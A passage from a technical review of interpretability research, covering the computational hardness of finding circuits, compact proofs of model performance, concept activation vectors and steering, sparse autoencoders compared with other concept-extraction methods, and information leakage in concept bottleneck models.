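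Adolfi and colleagues prove that many of these questions are also hard to answer approximately, which matters because few researchers need the very smallest circuit. For these questions, it is hard to guarantee an answer within a fixed number of parts of the best one, or within a fixed factor of it, or to find the right answer with high probability.

Another hope rests on what Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit hypothesis, the idea that networks carry out their abilities with small circuits. Some hard problems become manageable when the object sought is small. If finding a circuit of k parts among n took 2ᵏ × n steps, finding ten parts among a million would take about a billion steps, which a computer can do quickly. Trying every group of ten would take more than 10⁵³ steps. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like the first, in which the exponential part depends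 only on k. Many circuit problems have no such algorithm, even when features of the network such as its depth are also small, unless the problem classes FPT and W[1] are equal.

Quasi-minimal circuits avoid these hardness results because they only have to be faithful and contain at least one part whose removal makes them unfaithful. If the network's parts are removed one after another in any order, faithfulness must fail at some step, because the full network is faithful and the empty one is not (otherwise there would be nothing to explain). Binary search finds such a step by testing the halfway point and then continuing in whichever half goes from faithful to unfaithful. With 1,024 parts, this takes about ten tests. The circuit just before the failure is quasi-minimal, since it is faithful and removing the next part in the order makes it unfaithful.

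But we know only that this one part is necessary. In the toy network, removing v₁ first breaks the circuit, and binary search returns all six parts. Hadad and colleagues found the same trade-off in their classifiers, where binary search was fastest and gave the largest circuits.

### What the hardness results assume

Theorists cannot yet prove outright that problems like these are hard, so the results depend on conjectures. Adolfi and colleagues use two. They assume P ≠ NP to show that no fast exact algorithm exists, and FPT ≠ W[1] to show that small circuits don't make the search easy. Their results on approximation assume one or the other.

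Neither conjecture is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which has turned out to be false. According to ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n, the number of variables. In 3-SAT, the task is to assign yes or no to each variable so that a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, is satisfied. In October 2026, a day after OpenAI announced a refutation, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Both refutations come with formal proofs in Lean.

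Results that rest on P ≠ NP are unaffected, including those that Barceló and colleagues proved for explanations of single predictions. FPT ≠ W[1] is also still open, but it has lost some support because ETH would have implied it. Theorists usually derived more precise claims, such as "no algorithm finds k parts among n much faster than nᵏ", from ETH, and any such claim about circuits would now need a new argument.

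None of this makes circuits easier to find in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A better reason for optimism is that these are worst-case results, a limit that Adolfi and colleagues discuss. Such proofs typically construct networks that encode a difficult puzzle, and training on photographs or text may never produce similar networks. Simas, for example, proves that checking a single deletion is coNP-complete in general, but could settle the question for the digit classifier because it was a decision tree. The tree's branches divide the 4.3 billion combinations into a manageable number of boxes.

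Nobody has identified a comparable structure in neural networks that makes the search for circuits easy. A heuristic may work because trained networks have such structure, or it may return a circuit that merely looks good on the samples, and we cannot tell which from the score on those samples. The worst case also deserves more weight when someone may have planted a behaviour, because a planted behaviour may lack the regularities of one learned from ordinary data.

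### Compact proofs of performance

The alignment-focused community has also looked for guarantees. The Alignment Research Center funded *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), and Paul Christiano provided the project's initial support. The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all its inputs, rather than certify a circuit near a few samples. They thought that understanding how a model works should let them prove this with less computation.

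"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models differed only in their random seeds, and each had one attention head and no multilayer perceptron. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

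The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the model gives the right answer when the lesser numbers are all copies of one value, and this holds for each value in the original input, then it also gives the right answer when they are mixed. So the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers. The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends mostly on a number's size, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers as the most harmful one.

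| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores and the path around the head both simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing compute further weakens the guarantee much more. Without a trick for bounding sums more tightly, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

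Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and describe their method as "pessimal ablation", because it assigns the most damaging values to the parts that an explanation leaves out. Hadad and colleagues' patching robustness applies similar worst-case reasoning to a smaller region. A loose bound suggests that the explanation has missed something, so researchers can use a proof to grade an explanation. In one family of proofs that assumed a simple form for the attention scores, models that fitted this form better had tighter bounds, though the fit accounted for only about 40% of the variation.

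The main obstacle is noise with no structure that anyone can describe. If 100 parts each have an error of up to 0.01, the errors could add up to 1, whereas independent errors of that size would usually total about 0.1. Unless the prover knows why the errors don't all add in the same direction, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores in a one-layer model, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical errors instead, and admit that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the model.

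*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. It cites further studies of them by Wu and colleagues (2024) and by Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Jaburi also contributed part of a proof to the original paper.

Gross and colleagues cite the verification literature, so alignment researchers did not entirely overlook it. They explain that they took another approach because existing verification methods mostly used only a network's architecture and proved robustness near particular inputs, while they wanted guarantees about a particular trained model on all its inputs. That was a good reason for their purpose, but it does not apply to checking whether a circuit is faithful near the inputs that researchers used to find it. In 2026, Hadad and colleagues published what they describe as the first use of network verification for circuit discovery. Alignment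 researchers had by then been publishing circuits for years.

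## Concepts as directions inside a network

Proofs and attributions describe a network in terms of pixels, words or neurons, but people usually ask about concepts, for example whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise a zebra. Researchers in concept-based XAI look for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the concept. They began with concepts that people chose, then found ways to extract sets of concepts automatically. Alignment researchers now do much the same with steering vectors, probes and SAEs, but they were late to adopt some of the checks used in concept-based XAI.

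### From example pictures to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
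2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v has length 1 and points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture x, calculate how fast the zebra score h rises as the activations f(x) move along v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
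5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

If the gradient for one picture is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so that picture counts. If 90 of 100 zebra pictures count, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that barely raises the zebra score of every picture gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that strongly raises it for 60% of them gets 0.6.

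Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on two standard image networks and found high scores for "red" in fire engines and for "female" in aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. They also tested it on a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, they found a fairly high score for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate.

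TCAV was tested on networks trained on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong. A network that relies on captions should do badly on pictures without them, so accuracy on those pictures gave a rough measure of this reliance, and TCAV's scores followed it closely. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The comparison favours TCAV somewhat, because nobody asked people to interpret its scores.

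### Testing against chance

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector about 500 times, with the same concept pictures but new random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In one layer, this test removed "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

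The test has a weakness because all 500 runs use the same concept pictures. Suppose the "concept" is 30 unrelated pictures, each run compares them with 30 new random ones, and the vector is the difference between the two averages. Half of each vector's variation then comes from pictures that never change, so vectors from different runs have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Their scores could consistently fall on one side of 0.5, so a meaningless concept could pass. A stricter test would compare the concept with many sets of unrelated pictures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes comparison with random concepts as typical.

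The same question applies to steering. To steer a language model, researchers usually take the difference between its average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and add this vector to its activations as it writes. A small step of size c along a unit vector changes an output score by about c × S(x), so steering takes a larger step of the same kind as TCAV. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats steering vectors and concept vectors as the same thing.

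Many steering studies include a control. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, used random vectors and ran t-tests over 14 renamed versions of a set of puzzles. But random vectors are a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions they are nearly at right angles to any direction that matters.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tried harder comparisons on a vector meant to stop the model Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. They scaled every vector to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The steering vector's average effect was 4.23, and they compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

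| Comparison vectors | Effect that 95% stay below | Vectors that beat 4.23 | Cosine with the steering vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Built from the same prompt pairs, with labels reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The comparison with reversed labels gave a corrected p-value of 0.016, missing the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But many of the vectors made with reversed labels were partial copies of the steering vector. The prompt pairs all differ in a similar direction, so reversing some of them at random usually doesn't fully cancel that direction, and rescaling magnifies what remains. All four vectors that beat the steering vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. The steering vector is therefore better than an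 unrelated direction, but this comparison cannot show how specific it is to the intended concept. A vector for continuing English text in French passed every comparison in both models tested.

Steering with a concept vector sometimes has little effect. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested vectors for 53 mathematical concepts. Subtracting a vector lowered a judge's measure of the concept by 0.18, compared with 0.11 for random directions, and adding one had no effect that the judge could detect. The paper concludes that steering is at best weak evidence for such vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors worked more reliably when the individual prompt pairs differed in similar directions and when the two sets of activations were well separated. Researchers can check both conditions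 before steering.

Probes are usually evaluated by their accuracy on new examples, which can show that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it. TCAV's derivative tests whether the model uses it, at least for small changes to the activations, and computing it for a probe would take only one backward pass per example.

### Concept extraction as matrix factorisation

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Automatic methods look for concepts in the activations. ACE (2019) cuts pictures of one class into segments, clusters the segments' activations and takes the centre of each cluster as a concept vector. ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023) instead split activations into additive parts. Fel's thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) motivates this work on practical grounds, reporting that heatmaps of the image regions a model relies on were of little use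 to users in complex cases.

These methods turn out to be versions of one calculation, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Put the activations for each image in a row of a matrix A. Each method then looks for matrices U and V that minimise

‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

where the columns of V are the concept vectors and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one image. The methods differ only in their constraints. The table shows these together with results for ten classes of images in the vision network ResNet50. Lower numbers are better for error and for instability, which measures how much the concepts change when the method sees a different part of the data.

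| Method | Constraint | Error | Zeros in U | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each image uses exactly one concept | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concept vectors are at right angles | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | U and V contain no negative numbers | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U, with at most K concepts per image | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |

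K-means assigns a picture of a rabbit in grass to a single concept, while NMF can represent it as a mix of "ears" and "grass". PCA reconstructs activations most accurately, but it finds directions along which activations vary, so it can miss a dog's head if every picture of a dog has one. It also allows negative amounts of a concept, which are hard to interpret. NMF is a compromise on every measure in the table.

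SAEs fit the same formula, since rebuilding an activation h as Dz is one row of A ≈ UVᵀ. Their main advantage is scale. Researchers typically ran the older methods on one class at a time and solved for U and V in ways that don't work naturally on small batches of data. An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients in a single step, and researchers train the SAE in batches like any other network. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the vision model DINOv2 for 50 passes over more than 250 million image patches. With 90% of the coefficients at zero, the best SAEs explained about 90% of the variance in the activations, compared with 67% and 55% for two forms of NMF.

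The two communities had some contact throughout. Kim and colleagues thank Chris Olah for code. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of TCAV, later worked on superposition with Anthropic researchers and then on *Archetypal SAE*.

### How much each concept matters

After extracting concepts, these methods estimate how much each one contributes to the prediction. ACE and ICE use TCAV scores, while CRAFT measures how much the output varies when the amounts of the concepts vary. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that this is attribution again, with concepts in place of pixels. In the last layer before the output, it is also the easy linear case. If w holds the weights for "rabbit" and a is an image's activation, then

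w · a ≈ Σ uᵢ (w · vᵢ),

so a picture with 2 units of "ears", each worth 1.5 points, gets 3 points from ears. They prove that several attribution methods, including integrated gradients, get the best possible results there on three standard tests of faithfulness. In earlier layers, the answer again depends on the baseline and on how concepts interact.

These estimates can also be made for single images and then grouped to show a model's different strategies. For espresso, Fel, Boutin and colleagues found groups based on foam, latte art and the cup's handle, though the largest group depended on the coffee itself. Attribution patching on SAE coefficients is nearly the same calculation, with the corrupted run as the baseline, so MI has neglected concept importance less than the difference in vocabulary suggests.

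### Whether a second run finds the same concepts

The comparison of k-means, PCA and NMF already included stability in 2023. For SAEs the issue became prominent later, notably when Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured the problem by training each kind of dictionary four times on DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed. They matched the concept vectors from different runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs:

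| Method | Variance explained | Stability (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE that keeps the K largest coefficients (TopK) | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with a learned threshold (JumpReLU) | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| SAE with a penalty on large coefficients | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

As a first approximation, they interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survive a new seed and the rest are replaced. The same average could mean that every concept vector turned by about 60 degrees. Either way, a researcher who names a concept and builds an argument on it may not find that concept in the next run.

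An archetypal SAE prevents much of this by requiring each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. The researchers first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres, then learn the weights. The relaxed version lets each vector move slightly away from its average, which brings the accuracy back to that of an ordinary SAE. But part of the gain in stability may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, every concept vector begins as one of the cluster centres, so runs with the same centres start with the same dictionary.

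A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known concepts. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked, for each object, whether the dictionary had a concept that indicated its presence. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time and TopK SAEs 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK SAEs did not do very well.

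### Whether the set is complete

A set of concepts is complete if knowing how strongly each concept is present is enough to reproduce the model's predictions. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee completeness. When an SAE explains 90% of the variance, the missing 10% could be noise or contain a signal that an auditor needs.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tries to predict when the model will misjudge a particle's direction. A linear probe on the full activations predicted the size of this error with an AUROC of 0.925. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) But no single SAE feature passed the paper's validation tests for the task.

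Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, measure a related property: whether an SAE can express concepts that people have labelled. They consider the cone of all directions that the SAE's dictionary can produce by adding its vectors in positive amounts. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the direction (2, 1) is inside the cone because it is their sum, but (0, 1) is outside because reaching it would require subtracting (1, 0).

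The labelled concepts come from models trained to make their predictions through those concepts. Rocchi and colleagues expect a good SAE to recover them by combining only a few of its own vectors, and they report that intermediate settings for sparsity and dictionary size work best. The limit on vectors matters because a large enough dictionary can express any direction. The labels are only a partial reference, since an SAE could recover every labelled concept and still miss one that nobody thought to label, which is the more worrying case for alignment.

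### When the data determine the concepts

When dictionaries are unstable, a better training method might find the right concepts, or the data might fit several dictionaries equally well. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) study when the second possibility can be ruled out. They model concepts as hidden quantities that generate the activations. The concepts are identifiable if any two such models that produce the same distribution of activations must have the same concepts, apart from their order and scale.

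Suppose a dictionary represents three concepts with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and up to two concepts can be active at once. The activation (1, 1) could then be the third concept alone or the first two together, and we couldn't determine which from any amount of data. If only one concept can be active at a time, the ambiguity disappears.

The general condition uses a dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent (meaning that one is a combination of the others). If at most s concepts are active at once, the spark must be greater than 2s. Otherwise, two different sets of s concepts might produce the same activation. In the example the spark is 3, which is enough for s = 1 but not for s = 2. The theorem also assumes that every combination of s concepts can occur. If wheels and windows always appeared together in fixed proportions, no method could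 separate them.

Squires and Ravikumar derive this from a general theorem that also yields a classic result about independent concepts. The classic result applies when the concepts are statistically independent and mixed linearly, and at least as many numbers are observed as there are concepts. Under these conditions, the concepts are identifiable if at most one of them follows a bell curve. If two or more do, a rotated version of the concepts can produce the same data.

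Ordinary SAEs do not enforce the spark condition, so they lack this guarantee. Researchers can check a dictionary after training, but checking a large one directly is infeasible. With 32,000 vectors and 20 active at a time, every group of 40 would have to be independent, and there are about 10¹³² such groups. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, but real SAEs leave some error. Two runs may therefore disagree because training stopped at different imperfect solutions, even if the concepts are identifiable in principle. For alignment researchers, the theory is most useful as a list of assumptions to question before treating SAE features as the model's own concepts.

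### SAEs against directions learned from labels

Researchers who already know which concept they want can learn its direction from labelled examples without training an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For detection, it used AUROC to measure how well each method recognised texts containing the concept. For steering, a language model rated whether the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and these ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

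| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
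| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Much of the SAEs' disadvantage in detection came from poor automatic feature labels, since choosing features with labelled examples removes most of it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The detection task was also fairly easy, as the word counter's result shows. A method could do well on it and still be unable to detect a concept like deception, which may have no characteristic vocabulary.

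Better labels did not improve steering with SAEs, and the linear probe was excellent at detection but poor at steering. A probe can have this problem when its vector also cancels noise. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first number in an activation, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to the first and second numbers. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its vector is (1, −1). But the concept moves activations along (1, 0), which is the direction the difference in averages gives. TCAV also takes its vector from a classifier, so its vector can differ from the concept's direction for the same reason.

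In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut *AxBench*. They labelled SAE features by matching them with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the SAE features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

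Their result shows that good SAE features for steering exist and that researchers can find them using labels. It doesn't show that SAEs beat simple methods on the same task, because the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that their SAEs represented well. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the selected concepts were easier.

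SAEs look better when side effects count. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed concepts from image models by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along the concept vector:

h − (v · h)v.

They then checked whether this harmed predictions for images that didn't contain the concept. A support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, was best at separating images with and without the concept, but its directions often harmed these predictions more than SAE-based directions did. The method that detects a concept best may therefore be the wrong choice for editing a model.

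These comparisons favour simple supervised directions for monitoring a known problem, such as a particular type of deception, if researchers have good examples of it. But supervised methods need labels, and SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody has labelled. Wu and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. An auditor could use an SAE to find a suspicious concept, then collect examples of it and train a direction that detects it more reliably.

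## Models built to predict through named concepts

Researchers find concept vectors and SAE features by searching a network after training, and the search may fail if the network never represented the concept clearly. They can instead design a network that has to predict named concepts first and base its answer on them. An overseer could then read the concepts from labelled units and correct any that are wrong. But these units often carry information that their labels don't describe.

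### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an idea from 2009 and applied it to modern networks. Their model has two parts,

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ),

where g predicts a list of concepts from the input x, and f predicts the label from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. There are three ways to train the model:

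- *Independent*: g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true concept values.
- *Sequential*: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- *Joint*: both learn at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. If λ is small, g can distort the concepts to help f.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray figures below are typical (root mean square) errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

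| Model | X-ray error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Models that predicted through concepts were no less accurate than ordinary networks on X-rays, but 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate on birds. Their concept units got 3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. The concept models also made fewer errors when each species appeared against a new type of background, with the joint model misclassifying 48% of birds and the ordinary network 63%.

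The main attraction was that people could correct the predicted concepts, which is also called concept intervention. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can change that value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying the right values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Real experts would make some mistakes, so this is an optimistic estimate. In a joint X-ray model with λ set to 0.01, however, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse.

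### How unnamed information gets through

A model that can use only one concept should do no better than that concept allows. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by training X-ray models with one concept each. Predicting the grade from one concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as good as the 0.42 for joint training with all ten. Their single unit must have carried a lot of information beyond its concept, which is called leakage.

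Joint training encourages leakage because g learns partly from the label error. But leakage also occurs when g is trained without the labels, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a sequential model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which could not help the model tell odd digits from even ones. Half the digits were odd, so the model's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

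This happens because g outputs a probability for each concept, and the probability depends on what the digit looks like. A 9 resembles a 4 more than a 0 does, so g might output a probability of 0.02 that the 9 is a 4 and 0.001 that the 0 is a 4. Both mean "not a 4", but f can learn that the higher probability usually goes with an odd digit.

Rounding the probabilities to "yes" or "no" removes this signal. In a similar experiment in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) found 67% accuracy with probabilities and 50% with rounded values. Yes-or-no concepts can also leak, though Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage purely to the use of probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digits. A rounded unit carries at most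 one bit, but 112 of them can carry 112 bits, and distinguishing 200 bird species takes fewer than eight. Mistakes can leak information too. If g misclassifies some 9s as 4s, a wrong "yes" reveals that the digit is odd.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the label y beyond what the true concepts c give:

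I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, measured in bits. In the odd-or-even experiment, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty. A model that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from c and another to predict it from both c and ĉ, then compare their errors. They tested this on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked, and left real datasets to future work. The estimate's accuracy depends on the classifiers. If the second one misses a pattern that f can use, the estimate is too low. On small datasets, the estimate was sometimes negative, though true leakage cannot be. The measure also misses any information that reaches f other than through the concept units.

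Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use decision trees to find which predictions to distrust because of leakage, which a single score for a whole dataset can't show. They train a tree on the true concepts to sort the examples into groups, then check whether the concept probabilities can split any group further. If so, the extra split shows which examples leakage affects and which concept's probability contains the leaked information.

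Leakage can also occur between concepts, for example when the unit for wing colour carries information about the beak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score this separately from leakage about the label, and report that their scores are good predictors of how much models gain from correction. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leakage between concepts is always undesirable, but that leakage about the label can be useful if the concepts are insufficient and designers control it. Much of the recent dispute is about this second case.

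### Should designers remove it?

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) blame the training objective, which rewards each unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A unit could in principle encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

In one test, a model had to name the shape of an object held by a robot arm, using concepts such as colour that gave almost no information about shape. A standard concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, while designs that pass on little besides the concepts were right about 24% of the time. The standard model's units also removed 28% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, which was not one of the concepts, compared with 35% for an ordinary network.

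Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards 3 when its concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Random noise in the units helps to hide any small deviations from these values. At the strongest setting, the leaked information about the arm's position fell to zero and accuracy fell to 25%, as it should if the concepts are all the model has. The remedy worked less well on photographs:

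| Dataset | Leakage, standard model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Leakage here is the average share of uncertainty that the units remove about attributes missing from the concept list. On CIFAR-10, the model lost more than three points of accuracy and most of the leakage remained. Almudévar and colleagues still found a practical benefit, because correcting many concepts improved their models but sometimes made standard models worse.

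Limiting what the concept layer carries need not reduce accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), a different penalty raised a joint model's accuracy on birds from 70.8% to 72.7%. An ordinary network reached 91.9% in that comparison, but only 77.4% in Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, where it did no better than the standard concept model. The measured loss of accuracy from using concepts therefore depends heavily on which ordinary network is used for comparison.

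*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Nobody can list every concept that matters for a realistic task, so a strict bottleneck will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper calls leakage "benign" if it supplies information the named concepts lack and leaves the information about each named concept in the part of the model that a correction changes.

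To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values and penalises any remaining error in the label. One model trained this way, with only 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units, classified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent model with the same 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model and benefited more from corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent model, compared with 4.5 between two independent models trained with different random seeds.

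The weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because hundreds of small weights on unlabelled units can together outweigh the top five. The 26-point gain in accuracy shows those units matter a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions if its concept list is incomplete. But a strict model's answer still follows entirely from its concepts, even when the answer is poor. The leaky model is better for someone who wants the right species and can correct a few attributes, and worse for someone who needs to know everything that influenced the answer.

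### Corrections that make predictions worse

A later paper co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), shows that benign leakage, as first defined, doesn't make corrections safe. It proves that a correction can increase the expected squared error by any amount, even when the two conditions for benign leakage hold as closely as we like. This can happen because the part of the model that predicts the label may have learned to rely on a particular combination of concept predictions, including their usual mistakes, and unlabelled information, and a correction changes only the concepts.

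Correcting only some of a model's mistakes about concepts can make its prediction worse, even without leakage. Suppose a model grades a knee by adding one point for a bone spur and one for a narrowed joint. The knee has only the spur, but the model misses it and wrongly reports narrowing. The two mistakes cancel, so the grade is 1, which is correct. If a radiologist corrects only the spur, the grade rises to 2. Correcting both mistakes brings it back to 1.

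Verghese and colleagues measured how often this kind of harm occurs on the bird photographs. They built 80 lists of 50 concepts each, trained models on each list with extra unlabelled units, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%.

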